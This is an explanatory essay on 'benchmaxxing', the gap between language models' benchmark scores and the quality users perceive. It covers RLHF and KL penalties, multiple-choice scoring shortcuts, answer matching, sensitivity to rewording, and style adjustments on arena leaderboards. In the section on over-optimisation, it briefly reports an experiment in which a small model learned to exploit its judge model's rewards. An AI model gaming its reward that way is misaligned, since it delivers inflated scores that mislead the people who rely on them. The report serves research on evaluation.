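# Over-optimising language models for benchmark scores, and the gap between those scores and the quality users perceive

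## What benchmarks score and what users judge

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare language models. Developers rely partly on benchmark scores when they train models, choose between versions and advertise them. Some models with very high scores still write answers that people find long-winded, formulaic or hard to read.

The slang for the suspected cause is "benchmaxxing". *-maxxing* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites a tweet of 4 August 2025 that defines the verb as adding optimisations that "only impact benchmark results". The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka made the term his word of the year in *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025).

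User-perceived quality is how good people judge an answer to be when they read or use it. Their judgment may not match how much the answer helps them. For example, someone may enjoy reading advice on insomnia but sleep no better for it.

### Three ways to score one answer

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers turn raw models into assistants, contains two answers to the question of how to sleep better. The first is a single sentence of the kind an early model would write, recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The second gives much of the same advice but has a title, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a one-line rule and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

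A test with a fixed answer key can't use the question as it stands, because it has no single right answer. The test writer has to replace it with something narrower, such as a multiple-choice item asking which of four evening habits most delays sleep, with coffee as the correct answer. Models that wrote either of Lambert's answers would probably pick coffee and get the same point, since the item doesn't score their writing.

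Some tests replace the answer key with a program that checks the output. This allows a wider range of tasks, but the check can still miss part of what the prompt asked for. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026), a talk from the human-evaluation company Surge, describes an example from IFEval, a popular test of instruction-following. The prompt asks for a story that uses the capital letter I at most once, and the program counts the letter without checking whether the output is a story.

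In a human vote, a person sees both sleep answers without the models' names and picks one. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) uses very large numbers of these votes to build the best-known ranking of this kind, called an arena leaderboard. Each vote records which answer won, but not whether the voter liked its advice, layout or length, or whether they slept better the next night.

An automated judge is another language model, which scores the answers or picks between them according to written instructions. The long answer should rank higher if the instructions give credit for each sound piece of advice, but it may rank lower if they penalise padding. Developers like judges because they can mark answers that no simple program can. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the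 examples of a mathematical proof and an answer with many equivalent written forms, and notes that a judge can also combine correctness with softer criteria such as clear reasoning. The resulting score depends on the instructions and on the judge model's existing leanings.

### How developers make an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting model does little except continue text. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on that model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and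 stopped.

Post-training makes the difference, and it usually has three parts. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example exchanges between a user and an assistant.

Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices: a second network that gives any answer a number R. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices like this:

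P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If one answer scores one point higher than another, people should therefore prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with higher scores. Lambert describes this stage as mostly changing style, with a smaller gain in ability, so a learned score guides the stage that most affects how an answer reads.

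Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with an automatic check wherever a program can verify the result, mainly in mathematics and code. Ackermann and colleagues describe the reward as often the sum of two terms, one for a correct final answer and one for putting that answer in the required format, such as inside a box. Neither term depends on whether a person could follow the working.

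Both kinds of reinforcement learning can include a brake called the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). Instead of the reward alone, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy frozen before this stage, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The KL term is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers that the model in training writes. It grows when the model gives high probability to answers that the frozen copy would rarely have given. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on the early model's answers, so its scores are most reliable for answers similar to those.

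The penalty for moving away from the frozen copy is uneven. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026), an essay on what this sort of training does to language, points out that it severely penalises new kinds of text but barely penalises the model for abandoning its rarer habits. The formula supports this, since its optimum is the frozen copy's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

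Suppose the frozen copy gives the plain sleep answer 80% of the time and the formatted page 20%, and the reward model scores the page one point higher. The optimal model then writes the page 65% of the time at β = 0.5 and 93% of the time at β = 0.25. A KL penalty can slow a drift into headings and bullet points, but it can't rule one out, because the frozen copy already writes them.

Many recent RLVR recipes leave out the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, but they warn that dropping it is risky when the reward comes from a reward model or a judge.

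### Where the scores come in

Benchmark scores can affect a model long before its release. A team deciding which data to train on can try several mixtures and keep the one that scores best. Training also produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the team can use scores to choose which to continue training and which to release. Developers also set the rewards used in training, and a team that wants a better mathematics score has an incentive to reward success on competition-style problems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the literature on AI evaluation, notes that developers may run benchmarks regularly throughout development because they are a fairly cheap and quick source of feedback. All of these choices can optimise a model for a benchmark without any test questions leaking into the training data, as happens when a team picks the best of fifty checkpoints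 by one score.

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF in 2022, is an early documented case of benchmark scores changing a model's training objective. RLHF had lowered the model's results on public language benchmarks, so the team, as Lambert recounts, added a term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary pre-training text. That was arguably a sensible fix, and it shows that paying attention to benchmarks during training is normal engineering practice. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), Lambert writes that raising scores is expensive but has a clear playbook, and that the hard part is knowing which scores to raise.

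Advertising is the only use of benchmarks that outsiders can count. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. The most popular was AIME 2025, a set of American school competition problems in mathematics, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems) came next. Mathematics accounted for 41.7% of the mentions of the fifteen most popular benchmarks. All fifteen rely on reference answers or on programs that check the output, and none measures how pleasant or clear an answer is to read.

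Outside that small core, developers' choices vary widely. Only one developer mentioned 63.2% of the benchmarks, and 38.5% appeared in only one release, which makes it hard to compare models across companies. Developers also label the same benchmark differently. Only 53.7% of the announcements that cited LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding, while others listed it under "reasoning" or "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created.

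Known faults did little to discourage people from using benchmarks. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after the report.

Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. That seems right for the announcements, but their study excluded the more technical model cards, and they say that companies probably run many more tests internally than they publicise. Their count therefore shows which scores matter commercially, but not which ones influenced training.

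### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The standard worry about optimising for benchmark scores is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. A score is useful because it tends to go along with something people care about. When people try to raise the score directly, the easiest way may be one that doesn't improve what they care about.

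Goodhart's law has a patchy record. Statisticians used to recommend locking test data away, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet and competed over it for decades. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Raschka cites a 2019 study of ImageNet, the photo-labelling benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s, which found that scores on the public test set were inflated but the ranking of the models held up on new photographs.

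He doubts that language models still have this protection, partly because an image classifier performs one task and a language model performs hundreds. He still considers benchmarks useful as thresholds, because a low score identifies a bad model even though a high score no longer identifies the best one.

Over-optimisation, the problem Goodhart warned about, occurs when training or selection keeps raising a score but the quality it stood for stops improving or declines. Ackermann and colleagues observed this in a small experiment. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on school-level word problems, using rewards from a slightly larger Qwen judge that was given the correct answers. The model learned to exploit the judge, and its true reward collapsed. Both models are very small, and a stronger judge would presumably be harder to exploit, so the experiment is better evidence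 that over-optimisation can happen than of how often it occurs in large models.

### Three different gaps

People who say "benchmaxxing" may have any of three complaints in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

A model can score well on a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to measure. The usual suspected cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. This can happen by accident. The developers of Tülu 3 searched popular open training sets for eight-token sequences that matched test prompts. Among other overlaps, they found questions from the MATH benchmark in a mathematics collection called NuminaMath. A model can also score well without memorising answers, by exploiting quirks of the benchmark. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognition, defines benchmaxxing narrowly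 as gains that come from such quirks. In its tests, several top-scoring systems reproduced a benchmark's expected transcript even where it didn't match the audio.

To establish this gap, a researcher must test the model on new or altered questions of equal difficulty and find that it does markedly worse than expected from its original score. Even then, the cause may be unclear. Lambert cautions that a drop on altered questions doesn't confirm contamination, since the developer may only have trained the model for a particular question format.

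A different complaint is that benchmarks can measure a real ability that users don't need. A model may genuinely be able to solve competition mathematics problems and still be no better at advising someone with insomnia. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for the underlying mistake of treating a convenient score as a measure of usefulness without evidence that it is one.

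The evidence here has to come from outside the benchmark, because the model would pass fresh questions too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which examined tests of common sense across 23 models, requires scores to predict performance on external tasks that call for the same ability in other contexts, and to add information beyond what the models' general strength already predicts. How well the tests met this standard varied by task. The paper also warns that cleaning up a flawed dataset may not make its scores more useful for choosing a model.

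The remaining complaint is that the training that raised the score made the answers worse to read. Heiner gives the example of a model that answers "What time is it?" with bold text, emoji, bullet points and several options. He describes a general pattern in which human ratings at first rise with the benchmark score, then level off, then fall as training continues. This is plausible, but he offers it in the talk as an illustration, and his employer sells the human ratings he recommends. To prove it, researchers would need to give the same prompts to versions of one model from before and after the training, and have readers judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Readers would have to rate the later version lower even though its benchmark score was higher. Everything else would have to stay the same, including any hidden instructions that the company adds to users' prompts.

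User complaints alone can't show which of the three gaps is responsible. According to Raschka, Llama 4 scored extremely well in 2025 but disappointed the people who tried it, which any of the three gaps could explain. Users can also disagree with each other. When GPT-5.2 came out that December, TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* (2025) reported that some users on X called it nearly a general intelligence, while others called it too dumb to count the letters in "garlic".

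Users who complain about a model may not have used the same system that earned its benchmark score. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, describes how choices at every stage of testing can change a result. The news site The Decoder, reporting on that analysis, lists the scaffold (the software that surrounds the model during a test) and the provider that hosts the model as two choices with a high impact. When a user gets a poor answer through one provider, the cause may be a fault in the hosting rather than a problem with the training or the test.

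## Multiple-choice tests: high scores without a written answer

A multiple-choice test scores a model only on which option it picks. This makes the tests cheap to run and easy to mark, and developers still advertise the results, especially those from GPQA Diamond, which gives four options per question. It also means that a model's writing could get worse without affecting its score. There is much less evidence about whether training for these tests actually makes the writing worse.

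### How a program marks the answer

A multiple-choice test might include the question of which evening habit most delays sleep: reading a novel, drinking coffee, taking a warm bath or listening to the radio. Evaluators can get a model's choice in several ways.

One is to print the question and the lettered options, add "Answer:", and look at the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next token. Another is cloze scoring, which leaves out the list. The program attaches each option's text to the question in turn and works out how probable the model finds it, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

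P(option | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × …

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| A. reading a novel | 0.10 | 0.0030 |
| B. drinking coffee | 0.55 | 0.0120 |
| C. taking a warm bath | 0.08 | 0.0016 |
| D. listening to the radio | 0.07 | 0.0009 |

The probabilities for the option letters add up to only 0.80 because the model gives the other 0.20 to other tokens, such as "The". The program ignores those tokens, finds the largest number in whichever column it is using, and awards a point for B. A model that gave B a probability of 0.95 would get the same point. The model writes nothing under either method, so the score can't reflect the length, order or clarity of a written answer. Cloze scoring does depend on the length of the options, because each extra token multiplies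 the probability by a number below one, but the test's author wrote the options.

Both methods are widely used. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes cloze scoring as the standard for ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations for the model to complete). MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, uses the lettered list.

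Evaluators can also let the model write a reply and have a program extract the letter. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) ask for a structured reply that contains the model's choice, because they consider the probabilities of the first token too brittle. The program ignores any prose in the reply, so the length and order of that prose don't affect the score as long as the program can find the letter. A model that writes "Caffeine keeps people awake, so B" gets one point, and so does a model that writes 600 words under six headings, explains caffeine twice, returns to the warm bath after ruling it out, and ends with B.

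What a model writes can still affect its score indirectly. Working through a problem often helps a model find the right answer, and the scoring program may miss an answer in an unexpected format. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) suspected this formatting problem when they compared Microsoft's phi-4 with its rivals in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. Llama 3.3 scored 66.3 on the MATH benchmark with a standard set of test scripts but 77 in Meta's own results. MATH asks for a worked-out answer instead of a letter, but the program has to extract it in much the same way.

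Answer options also seem to make models write more. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that all 17 models they tested wrote more when they were given the options than when they were given the question alone. Typically, a model solved the problem first. If its result wasn't among the options, it tried again or went through them one by one. The extra text did not lower its score.

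### Right answers without the question

One question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, asks for the total change in entropy when some nitrogen gas slowly doubles its volume. Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, which wasn't an option, so it chose 3.2 J/K as the nearest. The correct answer was 0. It was the only option without "J/K" after the number, so someone who knew nothing about entropy might have guessed it.

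Chandak and colleagues measured how well a model can score using only such giveaways. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question, then tested it the same way on items it hadn't trained on. Where a dataset had no training portion, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

The last column of the table adds a simple correction for guessing. If a model can identify the answer to a share s of the items and guesses the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)c, where c is the accuracy of pure guessing. Solving for s gives a rough estimate of the share of items whose options reveal the answer.

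| Benchmark | Pure guessing | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (a repaired part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
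| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMLU does best, probably because many of its questions come from real examinations. Attempts to improve on older tests did badly. Another team built GoldenSwag to fix HellaSwag's faults, but even more of its answers could be found from the options alone. The original TruthfulQA let models find the right answer by picking the odd one out. A later version has only two options, and the fine-tuned model got 83% on it from the options alone. MMLU-Pro added wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, which should have made guessing harder, but the share of items that could be answered from the options rose from about 19% to about 34%. Language models seem to find it easy to spot wrong answers written by another model.

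These figures show how much information the options contain, not how much of it models use. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not need the cues. Subtracting 41 points from a model's MMLU-Pro score would therefore be a mistake. The risk that a model relies on the cues is greater if its developer trains it on large amounts of multiple-choice data, because rewarding the right letter also rewards using any cue that leads to it.

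### Guessing the question

If a model scores highly without seeing the questions, the test isn't necessarily broken. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a set of answer choices containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might use a shallow cue and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three are hard to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and pick the can for that reason. It would then be using much of the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

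Their toolkit, BenchMarker, is meant to separate these cases. Three large models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) see only the options, reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess the question. A judge model compares the guess with the real question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models chose correctly but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of items with an apparent shortcut from 83% to 6%. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change Balepur and colleagues' ranking of ten models.

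The 6% figure is uncertain because the judge agreed with human annotators on only 82% of a validation sample, and because a model's stated guess at the question may not reflect how it picked its answer.

The result also doesn't apply directly to Chandak and colleagues' experiment, although both teams report 83% for a version of TruthfulQA. Balepur and colleagues prompted large models that can reason about a missing question, while Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to tell right options from wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues got similar accuracy on TruthfulQA v2, HellaSwag and MMLU from DeBERTa, an older type of model with about half a billion parameters, which is very unlikely to have been reconstructing exam questions. The trained classifiers probably relied mostly on surface cues, which the large models at the top of the rankings can often do without.

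Badly written questions affected the rankings more than shortcuts did. Balepur and colleagues checked each item against 19 rules that educators use, such as having one right answer and stating the question clearly. Models did worse on items that broke at least two rules, and removing those items moved some models by up to two places. MMLU-Pro's machine-written options contributed to this problem too. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits some particles. The option marked correct is "zero", but "does not change", which means the same thing, is marked wrong.

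### Marking a free answer against a reference

The obvious remedy is to remove the options. In answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether that answer agrees with a reference answer. This is usually easier than judging an answer without a reference, since the second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

Chandak and colleagues compared methods of marking with Scott's π, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

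π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which two markers agree, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often they mark answers correct. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and a marker passes all of them. The marker's verdicts match the correct ones 70% of the time, so Pₒ is 0.7. The average pass rate across the two sets of verdicts is 85%, so Pₑ is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and π is about −0.18, which is worse than chance.

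The first test used hard problems from MATH, where a rule-based program can check whether a free answer is right. Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice marks agreed poorly with the program's grades for its free answers (π = 0.26). In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option for a problem it got wrong without the options. Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.97 with the program. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 when it was given a reference answer and 0.72 when it was not.

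To measure agreement with people, two members of the team marked about 800 free-form answers on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, using the reference answers, web searches and calculators. They kept only the questions that made sense without options and had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. On these, the best models at matching answers to the reference agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice marks and judges without a reference agreed less well with the human marks.

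Answer matching therefore works well for questions with short, definite answers. The filter removed more than half of the questions, including an especially large share of those on law, history and psychology in MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once. Developers might find out if the method became popular.

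Even a matcher that works as intended doesn't measure how well an answer reads. Its instructions allow a response to contain more information than the reference, provided that it covers everything in the reference, so the rambling 600 words about coffee would still pass. With models that reason at length, the matcher receives only the final answer.

### One question in many wordings

Benchmarks normally ask each question in one fixed wording, but users phrase questions in their own way. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) studied how much this affects eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They took 500 problems each from MMLU, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-Hard, of which only MMLU is multiple-choice. A language model reworded each problem, for example by making it more polite, retelling it as a chef might or splitting it into smaller questions.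 Another model removed any version whose answer had changed, leaving about 20 versions per problem.

Worst-case accuracy in this study is the share of problems a model got right in the original wording and in every rewording. Best-case accuracy is the share it got right in at least one. The gap between the two averaged 74.7 points over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, phi-4 scored 80.6% with the original wording, 21.4% in the worst case and 95.6% in the best.

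No single version of the test produced either end of the 75-point span, so the span doesn't show that a change of wording can move a model's score by that much. The span also widens as researchers add more rewordings, even if the model is very reliable. A model with a 95% chance of getting any given wording right, independently of the others, would score about 95% whichever wording the benchmark used. With the original and 20 rewordings, it would get all 21 right for only 0.95²¹, or 34%, of the problems. It would almost never get all of them wrong, so the span would be about 66 points. With five rewordings, the span would be about 26 points.

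Arithmetic also partly explains some of the other results. Thakur and colleagues found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, partly because a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points.

Splitting a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of models' right answers into wrong ones, and changing only the white space did the same to 11.7%. These changes also turned some wrong answers into right ones, so the net effect on a score would be smaller. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the prompt template or the version of the dataset shifted accuracy on mathematics tests by several points.

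Some of the rewordings may have been unfair. In the paper's opening example, phi-4 correctly adds up the thickness of four books, but when the problem is reworded as a string of questions, it replies that it doesn't have enough information. The example shows only part of the rewording, and that part contains none of the measurements. If the full version left them out too, phi-4 was right. Thakur and colleagues got broadly similar results with other models as validator and judge, but they didn't check any of these models against people.

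Even if many of the rewordings were faulty, many correct answers probably depend on the wording of the question. Someone who asks about the same thing in their own words may not get the answer that was marked correct on the test.

### Practising the format

Models can also improve at a test by practising its format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the model to see any test questions. It includes choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores and adding question-and-answer templates to the pre-training data. Their paper describes this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and compares it to the altitude training that helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

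To measure the effect, the team tested 56 base models, meaning models without post-training. For the same amount of pre-training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, so the gap nearly disappeared, as one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on similar material.

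The format could also make the gap appear or disappear. The table shows the percentage-point difference between newer and older models that had used the same amount of computation.

| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Lettered options | Lettered options, after the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had a clear advantage only when the answer options came with letters. If they had memorised the test questions, they should have had some advantage under cloze scoring too. Most of their lead on MMLU therefore seems to have come from skill at answering lettered questions, and there was little sign that they knew more. The team found similar results in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different today.

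Testing on new questions can't detect this kind of preparation. Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on American school mathematics contests from November 2024, held after they had collected its training data. It did better than much larger models, and they reasonably concluded that contamination didn't explain its high score on MATH. But a new contest contains the same kind of problem as an old one, so the result doesn't show how phi-4 would do on mathematics that looks different.

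Removing the answer options makes the test more thorough and changes the rankings. When Chandak and colleagues switched from multiple choice to free answers, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Several proprietary chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. The researchers suggest that developers had optimised these models for conversation. The changes are consistent with some developers preparing their models more for multiple-choice questions than others do, but the researchers didn't know what any of the models had been trained on and measured only whether the answers were correct.

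### What multiple-choice training does to ordinary answers

None of these results shows that multiple-choice training makes a model's ordinary answers longer, more repetitive or less pleasant to read, and there is little direct evidence for that claim. A good test would be a blind comparison between two copies of a model trained on the same questions, one with lettered options and one with free answers. The closest published results provide much weaker evidence than such a comparison would.

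*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) examines a model fine-tuned on OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions. On almost all of 15 randomly chosen MMLU topics, the tuned model was less certain of its answers and got fewer of them right. The proposed explanation is that training the model on answer letters in one setting confused it about answer letters in another. If so, the model may have kept its knowledge and lost only some of its ability to express it as a letter. The study also tested the model on eight simple prompts, including a request for a joke, but this checked only whether the responses were coherent and did not measure their length or readers' preferences.

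Phi-4 offers a before-and-after comparison that includes open-ended answers. One stage of its post-training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. Just over half of the stage's roughly 250,000 examples came from general multiple-choice questions. In most pairs, the two outputs were single tokens, one that raised the model's chance of eventually reaching the right answer and one that lowered it.

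After practice with multiple-choice questions, phi-4's score on ArenaHard, where a GPT-4 judge marks answers to open-ended prompts, rose from 56.7 to 66.5, which gives no sign that the practice harmed its free writing. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 66.2 to 63.0.

We can learn little about multiple choice from either change. Nearly all the other examples were mathematics and code, the judge was automated rather than human, and pairs of single tokens put little direct pressure on style. The fall on IFEval may not have come from this data. Abdin and colleagues also trained a version that skipped this stage and learned only from a judge's preferences between whole answers, and it also scored 63.0.

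The length of a model's answers probably depends more on the text in its training examples than on the format of the questions. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports on a model tuned on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. In a small human evaluation, the annotator often found the more detailed answers more helpful, even when the shorter ones met the request about equally well. If models copy the length of their examples, training on multiple-choice answers that contain only a letter should, if anything, shorten their answers. Multiple-choice data would be more likely to lengthen them if each letter followed a long worked solution.

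Abdin and colleagues' remarks about their own model, phi-4, are consistent with this. They acknowledge that it sometimes gives long, elaborate answers to simple problems, which could make it tedious to use. They attribute this to the large number of chain-of-thought examples (solutions that set out every step) in its training data, and don't mention multiple choice as a cause.

Phi-4 also has trouble with detailed instructions, such as a request for a particular table layout, which its developers do attribute partly to training data focused on question answering and reasoning. It beat the same-sized Qwen 2.5 14B by 56.1 to 42.9 on GPQA but lost by 63.0 to 78.7 on IFEval. Focusing on the skills that question-answering tests reward may well have made the model less useful in other ways, although neglect of other skills would explain this without any harm from the multiple-choice format.

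The team was also willing to accept a lower score when it thought a benchmark rewarded the wrong thing. Phi-4 could rarely answer the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly. Abdin and colleagues trained it to decline such questions instead of making up answers, which they considered better for users, and the finished model scored lower than the base model.

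## Why public votes favour long and heavily formatted answers

A model's writing can decide a public vote, though it has little effect on a multiple-choice score. Arena's voters see both answers in full, so anything visible on the page can affect their choice. Longer answers with more headings, bold text and lists tend to win. People disagree about what this means, because the longer answers may also have been better.

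### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to fit reward models. Here it gives a strength β to each language model instead of a number to each answer:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

A program uses logistic regression to find the model strengths that make the votes most probable. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 in the column for the model on the right and 0 in every other column.

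Only the differences between strengths matter, so a leaderboard can choose any reference point and scale. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French government's arena, Compar:IA, use the customary one, which resembles chess ratings:

rating = 1000 + 400 × β / ln 10

One unit of strength therefore equals about 174 rating points. If A is D points ahead of B, A's chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

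| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model with a 50-point lead over another still loses three in seven votes between them, although the lead looks large in a table. The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 76% of the time.

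Arena's *FAQ* gives several reasons for choosing this model, including that it's easy to add further terms, which style control depends on.

### Adding style to the formula

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running the leaderboard, added four measures of style to the regression. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains, these were an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each has its own coefficient γ:

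P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ_length·z_length + γ_header·z_header + γ_bold·z_bold + γ_list·z_list)

Each z compares the two answers on one measure f. The program calculates (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), then normalises the result across all votes to make the coefficients comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

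The estimated coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

Suppose two models are equally capable, so that β_A = β_B, and use the same formatting, but A writes 800 tokens where B writes 400. The relative difference is 400/1200, or one third. LMSYS's post doesn't give the standard deviation used to normalise this number. If it is also about one third, z_length is 1 and

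P(A beats B) = σ(0.249) ≈ 56%

With a standard deviation of 0.2, the answer would be 60%, and with 0.5 it would be 54%. Without the style terms, the regression would attribute A's extra wins to its strength, and A would lead by about 43 points in an arena with only these two models. With the style terms, the two models would get the same rating.

A 43-point difference can matter a lot near the top of a ranking. On the first leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which ranks models by votes from users of the company's own chat application, 45 points separated first place from fifth. In those votes, before any adjustment, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

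### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS published its 2024 ranks with each kind of adjustment. Several models can share a rank when the votes are too few to separate them.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
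| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell a long way, while Anthropic's Claude models rose. This matched a common complaint at the time from people who had used both GPT-4o mini and Claude, that GPT-4o mini ranked too high and Claude too low. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first and GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh.

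Adjusting for style can move current models even further. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues saw style control move GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. In their own analysis of about 127,000 French votes, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

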